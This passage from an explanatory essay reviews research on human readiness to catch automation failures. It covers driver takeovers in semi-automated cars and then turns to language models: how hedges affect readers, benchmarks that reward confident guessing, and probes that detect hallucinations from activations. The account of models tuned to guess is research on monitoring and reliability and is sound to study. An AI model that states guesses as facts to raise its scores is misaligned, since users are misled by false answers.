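Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first real steering or braking. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or tablet or looking at a screen, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

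The driver in the table had her hands on the wheel five seconds before she knew what to do with it, so ten seconds is less generous than it looks next to 2.7. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf proposed in 2015 that drivers ready their hands and feet while still taking in the scene. Their first tests suggested that this physical response is mostly reflex and hardly depends on how distracted the driver was. If so, gripping the wheel quickly is weak evidence that the driver has understood the situation. For example, a driver who brakes hard after 3 seconds has a good takeover time but may still cause a crash if a truck is close behind.

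Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that a driver's response to a talking car may not show that the driver is ready to take over. For example, a car approaching roadworks asks the driver to look ahead, and the driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or just done as asked, and the reply could express confidence in the car rather than any ability to steer it. Asking which lane is open would be a better test, but it takes time and attention. If the car gives ten seconds' warning and the exchange takes four, the driver has six left for the maneuver. Feng notes that conversation has made drivers on a test track seem more engaged, but that there is no evidence so far that they take over better.

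The average takeover time also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and the time limit matters most for them. If, hypothetically, one driver in 100 needed more than ten seconds, a fleet that issues 10,000 takeover requests a day would start 100 emergency stops a day, some of them in a live motorway lane.

### When the car raises no alert

A car can request a takeover only when it detects that it needs one. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB's official report, found that the car's emergency braking system gave no warning and didn't brake, and that the driver took no evasive action. In a Level 2 car, the driver is the only safeguard against silent failures like this one.

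One possible remedy is to show drivers what the car has detected, so that they can spot what it has missed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Awareness to Intent*, using a simulator and 48 drivers in four groups of 12. One group saw colored boxes around every object the car had detected, and another saw a green line marking the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

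Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the car raised no alert. In three of them the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three it was hidden at first, for instance behind a parked car or an advertising board. The displays did contain clues, such as a missing box around a pedestrian or a green line that ran straight through one.

The drivers took over in 186 of the 218 cases in the summary of results and did not in 32, or about 15%. On average, they acted 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. That margin was about a second shorter when the hazard was hidden rather than visible, and about 0.6 seconds shorter in darkness. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a takeover in darkness were also about a fifteenth of the odds in daylight. At that ratio, if 95% of drivers took over in some daytime situation, 56%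 would do so at night.

The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. They did affect how drivers felt:

| Compared with no display | Self-rated awareness (scale up to 7) | Trust in the car (highest rating 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | +0.61 | no significant change |
| Intended path | no significant change | +15.5 |
| Both | no significant change | +20.8 |

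The result in the third row should worry designers, because drivers who saw both displays trusted the car much more during a drive in which it failed six times but weren't significantly better at catching the failures.

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic. In a second analysis, they traced a path from each display to higher awareness and from awareness to more takeovers, and concluded that the displays help by making drivers more aware. The difficulty is that drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had gone. A driver who has just braked in time will probably remember having been alert, so the link could run from success to awareness. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. (The paper is also inconsistent about the night drives. Its discussion credits drivers with higher awareness at night, while its results show lower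 awareness.)

The displays may still help, because with 12 drivers per display the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The drivers had practiced on a silent failure and then met six in one drive, so they had good reason to stay alert. Drivers who haven't seen a failure for a year would presumably miss more than 15% of failures. The simulator paused as soon as someone braked or steered, so nobody measured whether the maneuver would have worked.

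The driver also has to notice when a box is missing, which is difficult. Only a driver who is already looking at the pedestrian can notice this, and that driver already has the important information.

### Poor visibility and second opinions

Some silent failures, such as those caused by poor visibility, should be easier to turn into alerts. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which also needs constant supervision. There had been four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and one of them killed a pedestrian. The investigators wanted to find out whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, and whether any of Tesla's software updates had affected this.

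A car can detect that its camera is facing into the sun even if it can't recognize a pedestrian, because it only has to judge that the picture is bad. This is a simpler task than that of the ferry's monitor, which had to detect something odd in a clear picture. But fog and glare also impair the driver's view. If the car requests a takeover only once its camera can see nothing, the driver may not be able to see either, so the alert has to come while visibility is still getting worse.

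Another approach is to have separate software watch the road and warn the driver. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) built a prototype that can stay silent, raise an alert, or keep watching until the evidence is clearer. They tested it on dashcam recordings rather than on drivers. It flagged 88% of the recordings that contained a crash or another dangerous event, but fewer than one in five of the seconds it flagged fell within the five seconds before the event. About 65% of the recordings contained such an event. These events are far rarer in ordinary driving, so, as with sepsis, a much larger share of the alerts would be false. The prototype merges its second-by-second output into fewer alerts, so it would interrupt a driver less often.

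### Three accounts of the same cruise control

If a Level 2 car can fail without an alert, its driver has to know in advance where failures are likely. Some of the best evidence on how drivers learn this comes from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed but slows to hold a safe distance from the car ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

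In a simulator study published in 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the same system. The first group got a correct description, the second got an idealized one that left out the problems, and the third got one that added problems which never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the study in more detail.

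The groups' beliefs moved toward those of the correctly informed group, so experience did correct false descriptions. But as the second group gained experience, its trust in the system fell steadily and didn't recover. Trust grew in the group that had been warned of too much, though from a lower start. It also grew in the correctly informed group, although those drivers met exactly the same problems as the second group, so a failure does less damage to trust when the driver expects it.

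The researchers also tested whether drivers used their knowledge at the right moment. They gave everyone a visual task to do while driving and counted how often each driver worked on it, since a driver who expects trouble should look away from the road less. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task as they approached a situation the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealized description started doing so only after the system had failed them in a similar situation.

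Drivers in the third group had been warned about problems that never occurred, and these problems tended to disappear from their mental models. By the second drive, the drivers were already less cautious in the situations they had been warned about. This was an improvement for them, because the problems weren't real.

### Forgetting a real limit

In the road study that followed, the forgotten limits were real. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 people with no experience of adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times in two months. Learning followed a power law, in which each drive teaches less than the one before:

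$$T_n = T_1 \, n^{-b}$$

*T*ₙ could be the time a driver needs to operate the system on drive *n*, and *b* sets how fast that time falls. If a driver needs 10 seconds on the first drive and *b* is 0.5 (both invented), she needs 7.1 seconds on the second, 4.5 on the fifth and 3.2 on the tenth. In the study, learning, trust and acceptance all leveled off after the fifth drive, when the drivers had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours.

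Trust and skill then stayed high, but the drivers' knowledge of the system's limits declined. Limits they had read about in the manual but never encountered on the road tended to drop out of their mental models, as the false warnings had in the simulator. Drivers can't tell from experience alone whether a limit doesn't exist or just hasn't come up yet.

Ten drives on a fixed route are a poor way to meet a rare limit. Suppose that one comes up every 10,000 km on average. The drivers covered about 370 km each, so the chance of meeting it even once was

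$$1 - e^{-370/10{,}000} \approx 3.6\%$$

About 96% of drivers would finish the study without being reminded that the limit exists, and by then they would feel they knew the system well.

The study had only 15 drivers, too few to show how quickly drivers forget a limit or how many do. But the same pattern appeared in both studies, and Beggiato and colleagues recommend that cars periodically remind drivers of the system's limits. Neither study tested such reminders. They would have to be rare or well timed, since hospital staff tend to ignore frequent messages that turn out not to matter.

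### Owners and rare failures

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by the American motoring association, has studied how knowing more about adaptive cruise control affects drivers. Its report *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* describes a University of Iowa comparison of 78 drivers with strong or weak knowledge of the system. A modest amount of information about the system's functions and limits was enough to create a large difference in knowledge between the two groups. *Understanding Adaptive Cruise Control* reports that, in the simulator, the better-informed drivers responded earlier when the system failed to detect an object ahead.

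Owning a car with adaptive cruise control teaches drivers less about the system than thorough training does. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* studied 39 people who had recently bought their first car with the feature. Their knowledge improved somewhat over six months of driving, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that they still knew less than highly trained drivers. Owners often know least about the system's limits, which they need to understand when something unusual happens.

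Another experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests why. Drivers used adaptive cruise control in four simulator sessions. One group encountered only the system's routine limits, and the other also encountered rare ones. Goldin reports in *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* that understanding improved with experience and was higher among drivers who had encountered the rare events. A simulator can expose drivers to a year's worth of rare failures in an afternoon without hurting anyone, so drivers can learn a system's limits better there than on the road.

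### One expert's six months in a Tesla

Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next), kept a diary of six months with a Tesla Model S and published it in 2017. She recorded problems with training, difficulty building a mental model of the car, and confusion about which mode it was in. She also found herself more easily distracted.

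Her awareness of the road became more variable rather than simply worse, according to *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), which cites the diary. With the car steering, a driver has more chance to look around and may notice more than usual, but at other times the driver's attention drifts. This would do less harm if people could tell when it happened, but the paper also cites Endsley's own meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found that people's ratings of their awareness correlate very poorly with objective measures. That is another reason to be careful with the self-ratings in the simulator study of displays.

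Software updates add to the problem because they can change how a Tesla drives from one day to the next. Endsley argues that users of a changing system may not notice what has changed or may fail to revise their mental models, and that they often get too little training. Suppose an update stops the car from braking for shadows under bridges but makes it slower to react to merging trucks. A driver used to the old behavior will still be on guard for sudden braking under bridges, and will have no reason to watch merging trucks more closely.

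The diary is one expert's record, and Endsley was an unusual driver because she was looking for lapses that most people wouldn't notice in themselves.

### Does reliability make drivers less ready?

Endsley draws a broader conclusion, which she calls the automation conundrum, from some 30 years of research. The more functions a system automates, and the more reliably it performs them, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what is going on and be able to take over. If she is right, improving the automation in a Level 2 car also makes its driver less likely to be ready to take over.

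Endsley cites a review that found 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 45% reported more complacency with Autopilot and 46% thought it improved their awareness. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) tested 26 drivers, both users and non-users of the system, and observed harmful changes in behavior when it failed.

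This evidence is mostly about whether people have automation, not how reliable it is. A list of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots caught the problem, and it can't show whether better automation would have left pilots less prepared. To test the claim about reliability, researchers would have to give people the same system with different failure rates. The AAA Foundation's experiment with rare events comes close, because the drivers who met fewer kinds of trouble were in effect using a more reliable system, and they understood it less well. The road study suggests why, since people easily forget a limit that seldom comes up. But both results concern what drivers know, and neither shows that they were slower to brake.

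Other findings suggest that drivers can stay ready even when failures are rare. In the study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers' mental models affected how they reacted to the failure, but their trust didn't. The Iowa drivers responded earlier after receiving a modest amount of information. So whether drivers stay ready probably depends a good deal on what they are taught and how often they are reminded.

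Even if the claim is entirely correct, a more reliable car can still be safer. Safety depends on how many failures get past both the car's system and the driver. The figures below are invented.

| System | Failures per million km | Share the driver misses | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Fails half as often | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Fails a hundredth as often | 10 | 50% | 5 |

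The driver gets worse in both improved cars, as Endsley predicts, but only the small improvement makes the roads more dangerous. In general, a system that fails *k* times less often is safer as long as the share of failures that drivers miss rises by less than a factor of *k*. If drivers already miss 15% of failures, as in the simulator study of displays, that share can rise at most about sevenfold before it reaches 100%. A car that fails ten times less often is therefore safer even if its driver misses every failure.

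This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the remaining failures are no worse than the old ones. Endsley mentions what the psychologist Chris Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, in which automation improves performance in routine situations but can make the outcome more catastrophic in unusual ones. Cars may therefore be most dangerous at the stage when they work well enough for drivers to stop watching but still fail often enough to need them.

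## Language models that state their doubt, and detectors that read it inside them

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine usually has plenty of time to check the answer, whereas a driver has only seconds to respond to a takeover request. But the chatbot user needs a reason to check, which has to come mainly from the answer's wording because chatbots don't normally display a confidence score. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent prose as everything else, and a hallucination stated without any doubt is a silent failure.

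### How much doubt reaches the reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal confidence of three language models with the confidence of people who read their answers. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D, much as KnowNo does with a robot's options. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own short answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

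In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers with their default explanations. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right, without seeing the model's own estimates. The table shows the AUC, which is how often a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. The sepsis studies used the same kind of measure, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Model and task | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
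|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models' probabilities indicated fairly well which answers were wrong, but very little of that information reached the readers. Readers were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 29 percentage points, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The researchers chose questions so that the model's confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. Readers who trusted the model just as much would be less overconfident on easier, everyday questions.

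In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models say that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", in explanations of different lengths. Readers' confidence followed the wording. It also rose with length. Long explanations, with a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, made people more confident than short ones of 34 words, and those made them more confident than a bare statement of nine words. The extra text didn't help anyone spot errors. Readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, which is no real difference. (Both figures are low presumably because the models expressed doubt or certainty on instruction, whatever their actual confidence.)

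Next, the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In this subset, readers' confidence was more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. This only simulated a chatbot with consistently reliable wording. Nobody spent a session with one, and people who did might learn to use it better.

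The matched wording did not lead people to choose more right answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people read the model's answer before giving their own, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but could not reliably choose a better one.

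### "I'm not sure, but"

In an older experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from ones Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but").

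| What people saw | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Answers with general hedges | 78% | 68% |
| Answers with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No system | 58% | 74% |

People without the system reached the same answer as the system 58% of the time. Of the two kinds of hedge, only the first-person one made a statistically significant difference. It raised accuracy by nine points, but only to about the level of people who had no AI system, most of whom searched the web. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, people who saw its answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without it.

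Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so a hedge contained no information about whether the answer was correct. It could help only by making people more careful, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. In the group with general hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48% on questions the system got wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% on questions it got right. At those rates, random hedging does more harm than good once a system is right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the same calculation gives about 74%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but a medical assistant worth using should be well above both, so its hedges would have to fall mainly on wrong answers to help.

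Developers also have to choose the phrase a model uses to express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that opened it.

| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
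| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, but the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is too large to be chance. Even if a model said "pretty sure" for exactly the answers that are 80% likely to be right, readers would still rely on those answers too little.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for answers without hedges. A company whose chatbot admits doubt more often than its rivals' could therefore lose customers.

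### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason why models guess. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. It compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise the student's score but never lower it.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model will certainly get 60 of them right, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right.

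| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Marks with no penalty | Marks with 3 off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Model abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

By the usual method, the model that guesses scores ten points higher, although it gave users 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language model tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give it fewer points than a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

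Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t$$

With a target of 75%, the penalty for an error is 3 points, as in the last column of the table. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule again, with the target as the threshold. Announcing the target matters because whether a model should guess or leave a blank depends on the penalty for an error. The researchers want the penalties added to the main tests already in use, since a separate test for hallucinations would do little to offset the others.

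Training on human ratings adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to build a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and a plausible made-up answer then scores higher than an admission of ignorance. Steyvers and colleagues also suspect this kind of training, but they suggest that text may be overconfident for another reason too. Once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is an explanation that supports it.

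Some hallucinations begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays after that stage.

Researchers dispute how far developers can reduce hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucinations on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that always replies "I don't know" never says anything false. Both claims can be true because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which presumably includes "I don't know". Their proof that no model can answer everything correctly therefore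 still allows for one that abstains whenever it would be wrong.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an older model from Meta, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It attempted about 80% of them and got fewer than 30% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 20 abstentions, at most 24 right answers and at least 56 wrong ones. If each right answer added a point and each wrong one subtracted a point, the model would score −32 or worse, while a program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0. Newer models may well abstain more often.

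### Asking the same question again

One signal of doubt that doesn't depend on a model's wording is disagreement among its answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, each of which would look like a fact on its own. The real date is in the autumn.

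Semantic entropy turns this observation into a score. Obeso and colleagues trace it to work by Kuhn, Farquhar and others in 2023 and 2024. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In its simplest form, the score is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose we ask when a certain bridge opened, and five samples give "1932", "In 1932", "It opened in 1932", "1930" and "1934". The first three mean the same, so the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

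$$H = -(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.2\log 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

The score would be 0 if all five answers agreed and log 5, or 1.61, if they all differed in meaning. The five answers are all worded differently, so without grouping by meaning, the bridge would get the maximum score even though most of the answers agree. The three birthdays score log 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three samples.

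The method takes about five times as much computing as a single answer because it draws five samples. For a biography with fifty names and dates, a program would have to separate the claims and check the spread of answers for each one. Kossen and colleagues found a way to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state without sampling, which takes less computing but is somewhat less accurate.

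Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model always answered 2 or 3. With only two different answers, the entropy can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, although ten samples could score up to 2.30. The model was wrong every time, yet its score was lower than for the bridge, where it may have been right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five samples will all agree on that answer in 59% of cases, and in those cases the score will be 0.

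Mistakes common in the training text are likely to be of this kind. A model that has learned a popular myth from thousands of web pages will tend to give the same answer every time. A reader who takes the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer is right makes the same mistake as a nurse who takes a missing sepsis alert as a sign that the patient is well.

### Reading the model's activations

As a language model writes, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates the probability that something is wrong. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

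$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, and *b* a constant. The parcel sorter used the same type of formula. If a model had just two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe had weights 1 and −1 and a constant of 0, the sum would be 2 and the probability 88%.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. Training required text with every invention marked, so they had several models write long, detailed answers about subjects such as science, famous people and court cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out each name or date, searched the web for evidence and labeled the item as supported or not.

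The labels are imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling process caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unaltered items. The process also labeled an item as invented when its search found too little evidence to decide, so a probe trained on these labels may learn to flag some true but obscure facts.

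The finished probe gives a probability for each token, and the highest one within a name or date becomes the score for that item. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Most of the expense is in the labeling. The researchers also built a stronger version by adding small trainable parts (LoRA adapters) to the model. Unlike the simple probe, these can change what the model writes. When training penalized such changes, the effect on the smaller of their two main models was slight, and the probe still had an AUC of 0.89.

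The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Math problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes lead on long texts partly because semantic entropy was designed for short answers and the researchers had to adapt it. On short answers, the result depends on the model. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy and the simple probe were about equal on trivia (0.91 and 0.92) and on math (both 0.85). The probes' clearer advantages are that they need less computation and can mark the exact word that looks wrong.

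Even with an AUC of 0.90, a detector leaves the reader with plenty to check. Suppose a display highlights suspicious items in a biography with 50 names and dates, 5 of them invented. If we accept false alarms on 10% of the true items, the probe with adapters catches 72% of the inventions. On average, it highlights 3.6 invented items and 4.5 true ones, and misses 1.4 inventions. More than half of the highlights are false alarms, but the reader can find most of the errors by checking about 8 items instead of 50. Checking 8 items at random would find 0.8 inventions on average, and semantic entropy would catch about 2 with the same number of false alarms.

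Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to make the model abstain. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, the program cut off the answer and printed "I don't know". The remaining answers were right more often, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical. Highlighting seems a better use of the scores, because a false alarm then takes the reader a minute to check instead of removing a correct answer.

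Many factual errors involve no invented item at all. If a model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Peace Prize, both the person and the prize are real, and only the connection between them is false. The researchers built their probes for names, dates and citations, so they make no promise to catch such errors. (The labeling process sometimes marked whole phrases, so the probes may catch a few.)

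### Features for known and unknown names

A probe can work even if nobody understands what it detects in the activations. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal itself, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

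They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents activations as combinations of a few active features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be stronger or weaker. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four types. For example, "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men" activated a "known" feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated an "unknown" one. As a check, the researchers tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were more active, as expected.

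A feature can go along with ignorance without having any effect on what the model does. To find out, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations directly. They added the feature's direction *d* to the activations *x* with a chosen strength α:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline to answer almost every time. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer once the "known" direction was added.

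In these experiments the added pattern was about twice as large as the activations themselves, so the results show what the pattern can do at high strength. The researchers compared it with ten random features at the same strength, to check that any large addition wouldn't have the same effect. They also altered the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the "unknown" pattern, and refusals dropped sharply. I find this removal test more convincing than the additions because it adds nothing artificial.

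The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama-3.1-8B. Obeso and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found similar features in 2025, which also affected whether a model tried to answer or abstained.

These features had much less influence on what a model said about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the Gemma models questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" The models leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and adding the "known" or "unknown" direction shifted the answer only somewhat. As in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internals gave a better signal of doubt than their answers did.

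A model can also recognize a name but lack the fact a user asks for. Its training text may include a scientist's name thousands of times but never the title of her dissertation. A feature for known names would then be active, and if it works as the experiments suggest, it would make the model less likely to abstain when it should. The researchers found another feature, in an older Gemma model, that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as "remains under investigation" in a news report about the cause of a fire.

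### Unfamiliar subjects

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can fail on inputs unlike its training data. Obeso and colleagues report encouraging results when the subject changes. The medical answers and math problems in the table came from datasets that the researchers kept out of training, and the simple probe did as well on the medical answers as on general factual texts. The math result is more surprising, because a wrong solution contains no invented name or date. The probe may have detected a broader signal that an answer is going wrong.

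Performance fell more when the form of the text changed. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts, however many trivia examples they had. Probes trained on long texts lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. This is inconvenient for developers because short answers are far cheaper to label.

None of these tests covers a subject with little information on the web, such as a company's internal records. The labeling process couldn't have checked such text, so the training data has no examples of it. An operator who wants to use a probe on such a subject would first have to label some of the company's documents by hand.

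### Old probes and new models

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model. In the earlier example, an invented name produced activations of 3 and 1, and the probe gave it a probability of 88%. If an update changes the model so that the same name produces 1 and 3, the old weights give a sum of −2 and a probability of 12%. The highlight disappears, and nothing warns the operator that the detector has stopped working. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old probe won't run at all, which is safer.

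How often an update would cause this is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who found their directions in the base version of Gemma 2 and then tested them in the chat version, which had been trained further. The directions still affected refusals, so some of a model's internal signals can survive that kind of update. But the researchers didn't measure whether a detector with its old weights and threshold would stay as accurate, and a model trained from scratch may share none of these directions.

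One way around the problem is to keep the old model and its probe, and run them on the text the new model writes. Obeso and colleagues tested such combinations among five models and found that the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe checked its own model's text. This method requires running a second model on everything the first one writes. The probes also did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because smaller models encode fewer of the facts needed to check it. If each new model encodes more facts than the last, an old model's probe will gradually become less accurate on newer models' text.

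Retraining looks like the better option, and it may not take much work. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when the researchers trained it on labeled text from Llama-3.1-8B as when they trained it on Mistral's own text. A developer could therefore keep the labeled texts, run them through each new model and retrain the probe on the resulting activations. With adapters, 2,000 labeled texts were enough to reach an AUC between 0.87 and 0.90 for three of the models.

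Reading doubt inside a model requires access to its activations, which most people who use a commercial chatbot through its website don't have. They can still ask the same question five times and compare the answers. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, uses only the answers, so it needs no retraining when the model is updated. However, a score that signaled trouble in the old model may be normal for the new one.

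Developers can check whether an old probe still works by running it on labeled texts from the updated model. If those texts contain 200 invented names and dates, a probe that used to catch 72% of them should catch about 131 to 157 if it works as well as before. If it catches only 100, it needs retraining.

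## Coding agents that stop to ask

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a coding agent acts on its own answers. If it wrongly guesses which database is the test copy, it may delete the real one.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, stops for permission prompts and for clarifying questions, but only the questions can signal doubt. The product's settings determine when permission prompts appear. When Anthropic studied the agent's use, the default was a prompt before every file change and command, regardless of the model's confidence. The model itself generates the clarifying questions, for instance when it is unclear which of two designs the user wants.

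### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 18, 2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It covers Claude Code sessions and a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

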